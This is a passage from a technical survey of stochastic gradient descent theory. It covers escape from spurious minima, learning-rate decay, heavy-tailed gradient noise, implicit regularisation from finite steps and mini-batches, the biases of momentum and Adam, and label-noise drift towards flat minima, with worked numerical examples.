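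Azizian and colleagues tested the formula on the three-minimum loss mentioned earlier, a modified version of the standard three-hump camel test function. For each of several step sizes η, they ran SGD 500 times from near the middle minimum, with Gaussian noise of σ = 50, until it came within 0.01 of the global minimum. According to the formula, the logarithm of the mean time is linear in 1/η. A line fitted freely to the data had an R² of 0.99, and a line with its slope fixed by the theory had an R² of 0.97. The times fell into two clusters, which roughly matched runs that went directly to the global minimum and runs that went through the decoy first.

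The theorem holds for small step sizes and determines only the exponent, so the number of steps could differ from the estimate by a large constant factor. It also does not show whether real networks have such barriers. If a loss has no spurious minima, E is zero and the exponential disappears. Based on estimates of this kind, *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes noise as a slow and indirect way out of a bad basin, which training may sometimes need but does better without.

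### Lowering the learning rate

A high fixed learning rate crosses barriers quickly but leaves the weights jittering far above the minimum, while lowering it lets them settle closer but slows the crossing. Shen, Herman and colleagues (2026) show in *From Quantum Tunneling to Classical Optimization through Instantons* that this tradeoff makes training time exponential in the number of weights when the noise level is fixed.

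With learning rate η on a quadratic bowl, gradient noise of variance 1 in each weight adds about η/4 per weight to the expected loss, whatever the curvature. With d weights the total is dη/4, so staying within ε of the minimum loss requires η of at most about 4ε/d. For 100 weights and ε = 1, this is 0.04. If each weight also has to cross a barrier of height 1, the factor exp(2/η) in the expected escape time is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

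Ozgul, Herman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization*, study block-separable losses, which after a rotation of the weights are sums of functions that each depend on a bounded number of coordinates. They prove that on these losses, SGD with a decaying learning rate comes within ε of the global minimum, with probability at least 2/3, in a number of steps polynomial in d/ε. From the same starting point, SGD with a fixed rate of order ε/d or smaller can need exponentially many steps in d.

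A rough calculation shows why the number of steps is polynomial in d. Suppose each coordinate has a good minimum and a bad one, where the bad one is higher by c and leaving it means climbing a barrier Δ. At rate η, a coordinate spends a fraction of about exp(−2c/η) of its time in the bad minimum. For all d coordinates to be in their good minima, this fraction must fall below 1/d, which happens at η = 2c/ln d. Crossing the barrier at that rate takes about exp(2Δ/η) = d^(Δ/c) steps. The rate can then be lowered as far as the desired accuracy requires, because no coordinate has another barrier to cross. The method resembles annealing, in which a metal cooled slowly settles into a better arrangement than one cooled suddenly.

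The proof needs several assumptions:

- The noise is Gaussian, equally strong in every direction and independent of the weights.
- Each block has a single global minimum, and its loss grows at least quadratically away from it.
- The comparison covers only fixed rates of order ε/d. The decaying schedule starts at a constant rate and ends at one of order ε²/d.
- A "spectral transfer" condition must hold. Langevin diffusion, the continuous random process that SGD with Gaussian noise approximates, forgets its starting point at a known speed. The condition says that one SGD step does so about as fast, up to a constant or logarithmic factor, and that the two processes settle into similar distributions.

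Ozgul and colleagues assume the last condition without proving it for general losses. Block-separability is also a severe restriction, because the weights of a neural network interact and no rotation is likely to separate them.

Their experiments went slightly beyond the theorem, covering a sum of double wells, a bowl with regular ripples, and a version of the double wells in which neighbouring coordinates interact. With a fixed rate, the median number of updates grew roughly exponentially with dimension on all three, in tests of up to 35 dimensions. With a decaying rate, the median at 400 dimensions was about 8 million updates for the separate wells and 53,000 for the interacting ones. The fixed rate was always the final rate of the corresponding schedule, and the team did not search for the best fixed rate in each dimension, so the measured gap may overstate the advantage of decay over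 a well-chosen fixed rate.

### Is the noise Gaussian?

The exponential waiting times depend on Gaussian noise, which almost never produces a very large draw. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that mini-batch noise does produce such draws. They model it with α-stable distributions, whose tail index α is greater than 0 and at most 2. At α = 2 the distribution is Gaussian. Below 2 the variance is infinite, and the probability of a draw larger than x falls only as x^(−α) for large x.

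Heavy-tailed noise lets the weights leave a basin in one jump without climbing its side. If the edge is a distance a away and the noise has scale σ and tail index α, a single step jumps that far with probability of order (ησ/a)^α, so the wait is about (a/ησ)^α steps. For a/ησ = 100 and α = 1.5, this is 1,000 steps. Halving η makes it about 2,800, whereas under Gaussian noise halving η squares the exponential factor in the wait. The wait under heavy-tailed noise depends on the basin's width and not its depth, which would explain why SGD often ends in wide minima. *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (2025) derives exit times that follow power laws in η for this kind of noise.

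Şimşekli and colleagues measured the noise in fully connected and convolutional networks on three image datasets. They found heavy tails in every setting, and larger batches barely changed the tail index. In most runs the index fell quickly at first, and accuracy jumped when the index reached its lowest point. *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a longer study, reports that the noise can be Gaussian at the start of training for large networks and large batches. It leaves the cause of the heavy tails open.

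The noise cannot literally have infinite variance, because a finite training set has finitely many per-example gradients at any given weights. The noise is therefore bounded, and a large enough batch makes it nearly Gaussian. The dispute is about whether it behaves like a heavy-tailed distribution at the batch sizes people use. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics*, conclude that the apparent heavy tails come from batches too small for averaging to make the noise nearly Gaussian.

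In statistical tests, *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (2022) found power-law tails across the gradients of different weights at one iteration, but usually not in the noise from one iteration to the next. Escape depends on the noise between iterations. Şimşekli and colleagues assumed that all weights share one noise scale, so differences in scale between weights could look like heavy tails in their data.

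Experiments that use heavy-tailed noise generally have to add it. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) found no heavy tails at random initialisation in its image-classification tasks, so it multiplied the mini-batch noise by a heavy-tailed random number to create them. The 2025 study of exit times does the same. These experiments make heavy-tailed escape a plausible basis for designing an optimiser, but they are poor evidence about how ordinary SGD behaves on images.

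*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) measured the noise while training nanoGPT, a small language model, on web text, and found heavy tails. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the dispute over heavy-tailed noise as still open and lists two rival explanations for the tails. One is that the strength of the noise changes with the weights. The other, specific to language, is Zipf's law, under which a few words are very common and many are rare, so an occasional batch contains something unusual and produces an unusually large gradient.

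### Noise that fades near a perfect fit

The barrier formula also assumes that the noise has the same strength everywhere, although mini-batch noise vanishes wherever the training loss is zero. The climbing argument still works if the variance depends only on the loss, but ΔL/σ² becomes the integral of dL/σ²(L) over the climb. As a simple model, let the variance be k times the loss. The escape factor is then

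(L_top / L_min)^(2/ηk),

where L_min is the loss at the minimum and L_top the loss at the saddle. Take ηk = 0.4 and a barrier of height 1. Escaping from a minimum with loss 0.5 costs a factor of 3⁵, or about 240. From a minimum with loss 0.01 the factor is 101⁵, about 10¹⁰, and from a minimum with zero loss there is no escape at all.

The case for noise is stronger because noise moves the weights out of poor minima but leaves them in good ones. *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (2026) supports this for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It shows that once the loss L is small, the probability of leaving the stable low-loss region in one step is at most of order exp(−C·b/(ηL^(3/2))), where b is the batch size, η is the step size and C is a constant. Each halving of the loss multiplies the exponent by about 2.8.

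Noise can also differ between minima of equal depth. With barriers of height 1 and η = 0.4, doubling the variance in one valley cuts the exponential factor in its escape time from about 150 to 12. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) calculates escape rates between a flat and a sharp valley and finds that uneven noise favours the flat one.

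But the variance does not have to follow the loss. The single ReLU unit described earlier is stuck at a spurious minimum where the loss is above zero but the noise is zero. More generally, the covariance of mini-batch noise from N training examples has rank at most N − 1, so a network with more weights than examples has directions in which sampling produces no noise. Azizian and colleagues' theorem requires some noise in every direction at every point, which excludes such networks when they train repeatedly on a fixed dataset. They cite a proof by Wojtowytsch that SGD still reaches the neighbourhood of a global minimum, and stays there, if the noise fades only at that minimum and is sufficient everywhere else. They do not work out how long this takes, and leave that to future work.

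## How finite steps and mini-batches change the loss being minimised

The barrier arguments assume that gradient noise averages to zero, which is true at any fixed setting of the weights. But the weights move between steps, so each gradient depends on where the previous steps landed. This dependence adds a small, steady bias to the updates, as if training were minimising a slightly different loss.

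### The loss that gradient descent follows

Numerical analysts find such a loss by a technique called backward error analysis. Instead of measuring how far the computed steps stray from the intended curve, they look for another curve that passes through the steps. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, applied this to GD. Suppose the curve solves dw/dt = −∇L(w) + ηf(w), with f unknown, and follow it for a time η. The starting velocity is −∇L + ηf. The acceleration is H∇L to leading order, where H is the Hessian. A Taylor expansion then gives

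w(η) = w − η∇L + η²(f + ½H∇L) + terms of order η³.

One GD step lands on w − η∇L, so the η² term has to vanish, which requires f = −½H∇L. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, so f = −¼∇‖∇L‖². GD with step size η therefore follows gradient flow on the modified loss

L_GD(w) = L(w) + (η/4)‖∇L(w)‖².

Gradient flow on L_GD differs from GD by an error of order η³ per step, compared with η² for gradient flow on L. On the earlier bowl with λ = 4 and η = 0.1, one GD step multiplies the weight by 0.6. Gradient flow over the same time multiplies it by 0.619 on L_GD and by 0.670 on L.

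The added penalty is zero wherever ∇L is zero. Barrett and Dherin prove that every local minimum of L is still a local minimum of L_GD, and they state that the penalty does not help GD escape one. The penalty does change the path GD takes, which can affect which minimum it reaches when there are many. For example, L = ½(ab − 1)² is zero all along the curve ab = 1. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, while each GD step multiplies it by 1 − η²(ab − 1)². Starting from a = 3 and b = 1, gradient flow converges to a minimum with sharpness of about 8.2, and GD with η = 0.1 converges to one with sharpness of about 7.9. Barrett and Dherin found the same tendency in a model of this form, where larger steps led to minima with smaller weights and lower sharpness.

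### What sampling adds

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the derivation to SGD that shuffles the data and uses each example once per epoch. Divide the data into m batches, and let gₖ and Hₖ be the gradient and Hessian of batch k's loss at the starting weights w. When SGD reaches batch j, the earlier batches have already moved the weights, which changes the gradient of batch j by −ηHⱼ times the sum of their gradients. After one epoch the weights are at

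w − mη∇L + η² · (the sum of Hⱼgₖ over all pairs in which k came before j),

plus terms of order m³η³. Over all possible orders, each batch in a pair comes first half the time, so the sum averages to half the total of Hⱼgₖ over all pairs with j ≠ k. Gradient flow on L, run for a time mη, gives the same expression with the pairs j = k included. The average SGD run differs from the flow by those missing pairs, which amount to

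−½η² · ΣHₖgₖ = −(η²/4) · ∇Σ‖gₖ‖².

Dividing by the elapsed time mη turns this displacement into a steady pull. Averaged over batch orders, shuffled SGD therefore follows gradient flow on

L_SGD(w) = L(w) + (η/4) · (the mean of ‖∇L_B(w)‖² over the batches B).

A shorter argument gives the same formula. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) points out that each SGD step is a GD step on the loss of its own batch, so it follows gradient flow on L_B + (η/4)‖∇L_B‖². Averaging these modified losses over the batches gives L_SGD.

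The mean of a squared quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance, so the penalty splits in two:

(η/4) · mean‖∇L_B‖² = (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4) · mean‖∇L_B − ∇L‖².

GD already has the full-gradient penalty, (η/4)‖∇L‖². Sampling adds the variance penalty, which pulls the weights towards places where the batches agree about the gradient. For randomly drawn batches of b examples, Smith and colleagues show that its average is

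(η/4) · (N − b)/(N − 1) · tr Σ/b,

where tr Σ, the trace of Σ, is the total variance of the per-example gradients. Halving both the learning rate and the batch size leaves the variance penalty almost unchanged but halves the full-gradient penalty.

Gradients of individual examples need not be zero at a minimum of L, so the variance penalty can move the minimum. It can also change which of two minima is lower, although at η = 0.1 and b = 1 a variance difference of 40 is needed to offset a loss difference of 1. If some weights fit every example exactly, both penalties are zero there and L_SGD has the same global minima as L. Gradient flow on L_SGD never increases L_SGD, so it cannot carry training over a barrier in that loss. Crossing a barrier requires the random fluctuations of individual runs, which averaging removes from L_SGD.

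### Two training examples

A model with one weight x and two training examples is enough to check the formula. Let the losses be ℓ₁ = 2(x − 1)² and ℓ₂ = ½(x + 1)², with a batch size of one. The first loss has its minimum at x = 1 and curvature 4, and the second has its minimum at x = −1 and curvature 1. Their gradients are 4(x − 1) and x + 1, so the slope of the average loss L is 2.5x − 1.5, which is zero at x = 0.6. At that point the two gradients are −1.6 and 1.6.

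The modified loss is L + (η/8)[16(x − 1)² + (x + 1)²]. Setting its slope to zero gives

x = (1.5 + 3.75η)/(2.5 + 4.25η).

We can find the exact answer by following both orders through one epoch. With η = 0.1, a step on ℓ₁ takes x to 0.6x + 0.4, and a step on ℓ₂ takes x to 0.9x − 0.1. Taking ℓ₁ first gives 0.54x + 0.26 after the epoch, and taking ℓ₂ first gives 0.54x + 0.34. The average is 0.54x + 0.30, which has a fixed point at x = 0.30/0.46 = 0.652.

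| Step size η | GD | SGD, from the modified loss | SGD, from the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.641 | 0.652 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.6047 | 0.6048 |

SGD moves towards x = 5/3, where the two gradients are equal, so their variance is zero. The formula accounts for about four-fifths of the shift at η = 0.1 and nearly all of it at η = 0.01.

The shift depends on shuffling. If SGD draws one of the two examples at random at every step, the average position settles at exactly 0.6, because an example can then follow itself. The standard deviation across runs is then about 0.25 at η = 0.1, compared with 0.05 with shuffling. Smith and colleagues point out that, in general, the noise under shuffling cancels over an epoch to first order in η, and they expect random variation between runs to matter less than people suppose.

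### Tests on neural networks

Smith and colleagues tested the formula by adding the penalty to the loss of a Wide-ResNet image classifier, which they trained on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with batches of 32. At a learning rate of 2⁻⁹, too small to provide much penalty of its own, the explicit penalty raised test accuracy substantially. The best penalty coefficient was 2⁻⁶, the same as the best learning rate without an explicit penalty. The formula predicts this match if the benefit of a large learning rate comes from the penalty. Different batch sizes reached similar accuracy when the ratio of the coefficient to the batch size was the same. Others have since added gradient penalties to full-batch training to do without mini-batches.

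In another experiment, Smith and colleagues separated the penalty from the temperature η/b, which many earlier explanations of SGD's benefit relied on. They took n small steps on each batch before moving to the next, with the step size divided by n. This leaves the temperature unchanged and divides the penalty by n. On a wider network trained for 400 epochs, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with n = 1 to 88.8% with n = 16, although training with n = 16 made 16 times as many updates. If temperature alone were responsible for the benefit, both should have reached about the same accuracy.

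Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, infer the penalty from the recorded movements of the weights. They subtract the movement that gradient flow on L would have produced, fit a squared-gradient penalty to the remainder, and compare its coefficient with the predicted η/4. They report that the method recovers the regularisation that theory predicts. They also confirm Barrett and Dherin's finding that a stronger implicit penalty goes with smaller gradients and higher test accuracy.

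### Where the modified loss stops working

The formulas are the first terms of a series in powers of η, and the series can diverge. On the loss ½λw², the exact decay rate is −ln(1 − ηλ)/η, whose expansion in η converges only for ηλ < 1. When ηλ is between 1 and 2, GD is still stable, but the weight overshoots the minimum at every step, which gradient flow on a one-weight loss cannot do. At η = 0.4 and λ = 4, each GD step multiplies the weight by −0.6, while flow on L_GD multiplies it by about 0.06 over the same time. The theory therefore does not cover the sharpest directions of networks whose sharpness hovers around 2/η. Barrett and Dherin prove that a safe range of learning rates exists but do not calculate its upper limit, and Smith and colleagues leave open how much of SGD's benefit comes from oscillations that their analysis misses.

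The requirement is stricter for SGD because the expansion covers a whole epoch, so mη, the number of steps per epoch times the learning rate, has to be small. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with batches of 32 an epoch has about 1,560 steps, and at the best learning rate of 2⁻⁶, mη is about 24. Smith and colleagues call the small-mη assumption extreme. Their experiments suggest that the penalty remains a useful guide where the proof no longer applies.

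The modified flow is also only guaranteed to be accurate for a limited time. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) notes that the flow is built to match a single GD step and then reused for many. Errors of order η³ per step add up to about η² over 1/η steps, but the derivation doesn't guarantee that they stay small over much longer runs. Slow movement along a valley of equally good minima can take that long.

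The rule that only η/b matters fails for very large batches. The variance penalty shrinks as b grows, and once tr Σ/b falls below ‖∇L‖², the full-gradient penalty is the larger of the two. Scaling the learning rate in proportion to the batch size then strengthens the total penalty instead of preserving it. Smith and colleagues expected this failure but lacked the computing resources to test it.

### Momentum and Adam

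Most practitioners do not use plain SGD. Momentum replaces the gradient with a running sum of past gradients, in which a gradient k steps old has weight βᵏ. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, handle this memory by replacing each old gradient with the same batch's gradient at the current weights, plus a correction for the distance travelled since. Averaged over shuffles, the step is then η/(1 − β) times the gradient of

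L + η · β/(2(1 − β)²) · ‖∇L‖² + η · β/(2(1 − β²)) · tr Σ/b.

The memory term, which contains ‖∇L‖², appears in both full-batch and mini-batch training, while the noise term, which contains tr Σ/b, appears only with mini-batches. At β = 0.9, the coefficient is 45η for the memory term and about 2.4η for the noise term, so the noise term is larger only if tr Σ/b exceeds about 19 times ‖∇L‖².

Both terms vanish at β = 0, because Cattaneo and Shigida compare momentum with a memoryless discrete step rather than with gradient flow. To compare their result with the earlier formulas, let ε = η/(1 − β), the distance a gradient eventually moves the weights per unit of slope. Adding the ordinary finite-step correction gives a full-gradient penalty of (ε/4) · (1 + β)/(1 − β) · ‖∇L‖². At β = 0.9 this is 19 times the penalty of plain GD with step size ε. The variance penalty remains at (ε/4) · tr Σ/b as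 long as an epoch is much longer than the momentum's memory. The memoryless step reuses each batch many times in succession, and this reuse cancels the noise term. Momentum therefore favours small full gradients much more strongly than plain SGD with the same effective step, but it doesn't favour agreement between batches any more strongly.

Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, separately for each weight. The averages have decay rates β₁ and β₂. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) had already applied backward error analysis to it, with full batches and with mini-batches. In Cattaneo and Shigida's version, the full-batch memory correction acts on ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the absolute slopes, with coefficient

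β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂).

In full-batch Adam, the coefficient of the gradient-norm term in the modified loss is β₁/(1−β₁) − β₂/(1−β₂). With the usual defaults, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, this is 9 − 999 = −990. A negative coefficient lowers the modified loss where slopes are large, so Adam drifts towards steeper regions. Setting β₂ equal to β₁ removes the effect.

Mini-batch noise contributes five more terms, all proportional to 1/b. Cattaneo and Shigida keep the two that dominate and summarise the noise by B = tr Σ/‖∇L‖², the batch size at which the variance of the batch gradient equals the squared length of the full gradient. With β₁ fixed at 0.9, raising β₂ strengthens the penalty on steep regions if b is well below 2B and weakens it if b is well above 2B. A similar reversal occurs near b = B when β₁ varies and β₂ stays at 0.999. They therefore recommend the default β₁ and β₂ for small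 batches and β₁ = β₂ for large ones.

The calculation ignores high-order noise, uses one noise ratio for all weights and drops a third term on heuristic grounds, so it predicts only the direction of the change, not its size. Experiments matched the predicted direction. When a small Transformer overfitted the WikiText-2 dataset, larger values of β₂ mostly improved its best validation score at small batch sizes and worsened it at large ones. A 280-million-parameter Llama-3 model, trained on 25 billion tokens without repeating any data, showed the same reversal in loss and in sharpness. Both experiments compare only Adam settings, so neither measures how much better mini-batch training is than full-batch training.

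### Which classifier training ends at

For a linear classifier on separable data, we can work out where training goes if it never stops. The classifier predicts a class from the sign of w · x, and the data are separable if some w classifies every example correctly. The usual loss then approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so we study the direction of w. The margin is the smallest value of w · x over the examples, after flipping the sign of inputs from the negative class and scaling w to length one. GD converges to the direction with the largest margin. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, cite a 2019 proof that SGD converges to the same direction at any batch size. This fits the modified loss, since both penalties fade as the classifier fits every example.

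Unlike GD, full-batch Adam maximises the margin relative to the size of the largest weight. For a single positive example x = (2, 1), GD ends in the direction (2, 1) and full-batch Adam in the direction (1, 1). Baek and colleagues prove that Adam can lose this preference when it processes one example at a time. In their clearest case, all the entries of each input have the same absolute value, so each example's squared gradient is the same for every weight. Adam's denominator then scales every weight's update equally, and single-example Adam converges to GD's direction. On ten random points in 50 dimensions, it ended at a direction that was neither GD's nor full-batch Adam's, and on another designed dataset it kept the full-batch direction. These results are for Adam without the small constant usually added to the denominator for stability. With that constant, earlier work found that full-batch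 Adam also ends at GD's direction.

*The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) studies mini-batch steepest descent with steps of a set length, measured in the various ways described earlier. This family includes Muon and SignSGD, which uses only the signs of the gradient. Without momentum, the paper's guarantee of correct classification holds only for full batches. Its counterexample has two inputs, (1, −ε) in class 1 and (ε, −1) in class 2, where ε is now a small positive number. The inputs have the same signs but opposite labels, so SignSGD with one example per step makes opposite updates. The weights move back and forth along a single line, and no point on that line classifies both examples correctly. With a full batch, SignSGD averages the gradients before taking signs, so the sizes of the entries still count, and the resulting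 signs point to the correct answer.

Momentum largely repairs this, because it averages the batches before the method takes signs. Li and colleagues prove convergence to a margin of at least

γ − 2(1 − β)m(m² − 1)R,

provided this is positive, where γ is the best possible margin, m the number of batches per epoch and R a bound on the size of the inputs. The guarantee is weak for small batches: with m = 10, β has to exceed 0.999. In their experiment with ten batches per epoch and steps of fixed Euclidean length, β = 0.99 was already enough to approach the best margin, while β = 0.5 left a gap. Baek and colleagues have a similar theorem for SignSGD with momentum, and their runs with β = 0.99 kept the full-batch direction at batch sizes of 5, 2 and 1.

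Variance reduction removes the discrepancy. At the start of each epoch, the method stores the weights and their full gradient. It then subtracts from each batch gradient the error in the same batch's gradient at the stored weights. Li and colleagues prove that this reaches the exact full-batch margin at any batch size, with or without momentum, although their bound on the time needed grows faster than m². Without this correction, single-example steps can converge to a different classifier even when they fit the data. When each input points along its own class's axis, the final direction depends on the number of examples in each class, not on the size of the inputs. In full-batch training, the direction depends on input size instead, because the hardest examples determine it, however few they are.

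## How noise moves training along a valley of equally good minima

A network with many more weights than training examples can usually fit the examples in many ways, and these solutions tend to be connected. If a model has D weights and n training examples with one target each, fitting every example exactly means solving n equations in D unknowns. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, point out that if the gradients of the n outputs are linearly independent at every solution, the solutions form a smooth surface of dimension D − n. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, that surface has 950,000 dimensions. It resembles the floor of a valley, where the loss is zero along the bottom and rises on either side.

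The full gradient is zero on the valley floor, so GD stops where it first arrives. Mini-batch noise vanishes there too, so it can move the weights along the floor only if something keeps the noise from vanishing. The case theorists understand best is label noise, in which the training code adds a fresh random error to an example's target each time it uses the example.

### The smallest valley

The loss ½(uv − 1)² is the one from the previous section, where the weights were named a and b. Its valley floor is the curve uv = 1, and gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant. Starting from (2, 0.1), that constant is 3.99. Substituting v = 1/u gives u² − 1/u² = 3.99, so gradient flow ends at u = 2.06 and v = 0.49.

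At any point on the valley floor, the curvature is zero along the valley and u² + v² across it. The trace of the Hessian, the sum of the two curvatures, is therefore also u² + v². It is 4.46 where gradient flow ends, and its lowest value on this side of the origin is 2, at (1, 1).

Each GD step instead multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²r², where r = uv − 1 is the residual, because the cross terms cancel when we square u − ηrv and v − ηru and subtract. Every step moves the weights slightly towards balance, but r soon shrinks to zero and the movement stops. Suppose the target is instead 0.8 or 1.2 at random at each step. The same rule holds, with r measured from the noisy target. Even when uv is exactly 1, r² is 0.04, so with η = 0.1 each step still shrinks u² − v² by 0.04%. Errors of the same size in either direction shrink it equally.

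| Training from (2, 0.1) | Where it ends | Trace there |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | (2.06, 0.49) | 4.46 |
| GD, η = 0.1 | (2.05, 0.49) | 4.43 |
| SGD with noisy labels, η = 0.1 | close to (1, 1) | about 2 |

The first two reach the floor within a few dozen steps. The drift along the floor is much slower, taking about 5,000 steps to cut u² − v² by a factor of ten, which brings the trace to 2.04. Halving η more than quadruples the number of steps. Because the noise never stops, uv still varies around 1 at the end, with a standard deviation of about 0.07, and continues to do so until the learning rate is lowered.

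### Why the trace falls

In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) proved a general version for networks of any depth and width trained on squared error. Weights with zero training error attract noisy-label SGD if and only if they locally minimize the average squared length of the gradient of the model's output among nearby zero-error weights. When the loss is half the squared error, that average is the trace of the Hessian.

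The noise moves training along the valley even though it has no component in that direction. A wrong target changes an example's gradient by a multiple of ∇f, the gradient of the model's output on that example. Moving along the valley floor leaves the output unchanged, so ∇f is perpendicular to the floor. If the label errors have variance σ² and the batch size is b, the covariance of the noise on the floor is σ²H/b, where H is the Hessian.

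Take a direction across the valley with curvature h, and let λ = ησ²/b. Each step multiplies the displacement from the floor by 1 − ηh and adds noise of variance ηλh. The two balance when the displacement has variance λ/(2 − ηh), or about λ/2 for small steps. The jitter is therefore about the same size in every steep direction, whatever the curvature. It raises the average loss by ½h · λ/2, and summing over directions gives

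(λ/4) · tr H.

This extra loss is larger where the valley is narrower, so it slopes down along the floor toward wider parts. The original loss has no gradient along the floor to oppose this slope. In the uv example, the slope reproduces the shrinkage of u² − v² by a factor of 1 − η²σ² per step.

The drift per step is proportional to η², so moving a fixed distance along the floor takes on the order of 1/η² steps. The analysis by Blanc and colleagues could cover only about η^(−1.6) steps, in which the weights move about η^0.4, a distance that goes to zero with η. Li, Wang and Arora proved that this description of the drift holds for the full 1/η² steps in the limit of small η. Their theorem requires a smooth valley floor where the loss curves upward in the same number of directions at every point, and a starting point from which gradient flow reaches the floor.

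Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, kept η finite, requiring only that it stay a fixed fraction below 2 divided by the sharpness. Starting near zero loss, noisy-label SGD comes close to a stationary point of L + λR within a polynomial number of steps, where

R = Σ (h/4 + ηh²/16 + η²h³/48 + …),

summed over the curvatures h. The first term is the quarter-trace. The later ones penalise the steepest directions hardest, and in the uv example they speed up the early drift by about 29%. A stationary point need not be the flattest place in the valley, so the theorem does not promise that training finds it.

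How the weights move along the valley depends on the covariance of the noise, and Li, Wang and Arora's theorem covers any covariance. When the noise is equally strong in every direction, the weights wander randomly along the valley floor while drifting towards a lower sum of the logarithms of the positive curvatures. Damian and colleagues construct an example in which mini-batch SGD cycles forever, so no fixed penalty can describe the effect of every kind of gradient noise.

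They also tested their result on a ResNet-18 image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation or weight decay. Full-batch GD fitted the training set perfectly and reached 76% test accuracy. Starting from those weights, they continued with SGD at a batch size of 256, flipping each label with probability 0.2. Test accuracy rose to that of ordinary mini-batch SGD from a random start as the trace fell. They then repeated the test from deliberately bad weights, produced by first training on random labels. Test accuracy started at 48% and ended within one percentage point of the same baseline. Ordinary SGD would not have moved from either start, because its noise is zero there. The experiment shows that training with label noise can leave a poor solution without crossing a barrier. It does not explain why ordinary SGD did so much better than full-batch GD from a random start.

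### Sampling without added noise

Blanc and colleagues observe that SGD with label noise of ±δ is the same as ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains each input twice, once with the target y + δ and once with y − δ. No model can fit both copies, so the sampling noise never disappears. Real data that a network cannot fit exactly might have a similar effect.

In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) measured when the noise persists. They trained a small and a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps each, with a batch size of 128 and the weights confined to a sphere so that the learning rate had the same effect throughout. The small network, which could not fit every image, settled into a steady jitter that was stronger at higher learning rates. The large one did the same at moderate learning rates, but at low ones its loss kept falling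 and its effective temperature, a measure of how far noise holds training away from the minimum, decayed towards zero. Ordinary mini-batch noise can therefore keep a large network moving only if the learning rate is high enough to stop it from reaching the minimum.

Sampling can also change which minimum training reaches in the first place. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021) proved this in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* for a model similar to the uv example. A diagonal linear network predicts β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where each coefficient βⱼ is the product uⱼvⱼ of two weights. Gradient flow conserves uⱼ² − vⱼ² for every feature j. It finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients when these conserved values are large, and the one with the smallest sum of absolute values when they are close to zero. For a single example x = (2, 1) with target 2, the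 first solution is (0.8, 0.4) and the second is (1, 0).

The second kind is sparse, meaning most coefficients are zero. It arises because small coefficients grow at a rate proportional to their size, like the modes of a two-layer linear network, so the feature whose coefficient grows fastest fits the data before the other coefficients become large.

The uv rule now says what sampling adds. An SGD step on one example with residual r multiplies uⱼ² − vⱼ² by 1 − η²r²xⱼ². A GD step does the same with the average of rxⱼ over all examples in place of the single value. The average of the squares is at least the square of the average, so SGD shrinks the conserved quantity faster. Pesme and colleagues show that SGD, in its continuous approximation, ends where gradient flow would have ended if the starting scale had been not α but

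α · exp(−2ηcⱼ · ∫L dt),

where cⱼ is the average of xⱼ² over the training set, L is a quarter of the mean squared error and the integral runs over all of training. The slower the loss falls, the larger the integral and the sparser the solution.

The experiment had 40 examples, 100 features and 5 non-zero true coefficients. At the same step size, SGD recovered the true coefficients better than GD. But when GD started from the smaller effective scale calculated from the SGD run, it reached almost the same solution as SGD at about the same rate per step. So in this model a smaller initialisation can do everything the noise does, although nobody knows the right scale beforehand.

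With noisy labels, the scale of the initial weights stops mattering. For a closely related model, Li, Wang and Arora prove that noisy-label SGD, started almost anywhere, finds κ non-zero coefficients among d using a number of examples proportional to κ ln d. GD with very large initial weights, where the network behaves like an ordinary linear model, needs a number proportional to d. With d = 10,000 and 1,000 examples, GD's expected error is at least 90% of what it would be if GD had learned nothing. For κ = 5, κ ln d is 46, although the theorem multiplies this by an unspecified constant. This comparison uses the worst starting scale for GD, since small initial weights would also lead GD to sparse solutions.

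In the fully connected linear networks of Corlouer and colleagues, sampling had no such influence on where training ended, because the networks were trained on fresh data at every step, which only one linear function could fit.

### Attraction to smaller networks

If a quantity grows by a fraction a and then shrinks by the same fraction, it ends at 1 − a² times its original value. The factor 1 − η²r² is the case a = ηr. Multiplying by random factors therefore pulls a typical run towards zero even when the average stays the same. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) use this in *Stochastic Collapse* to explain why SGD removes parts of a network.

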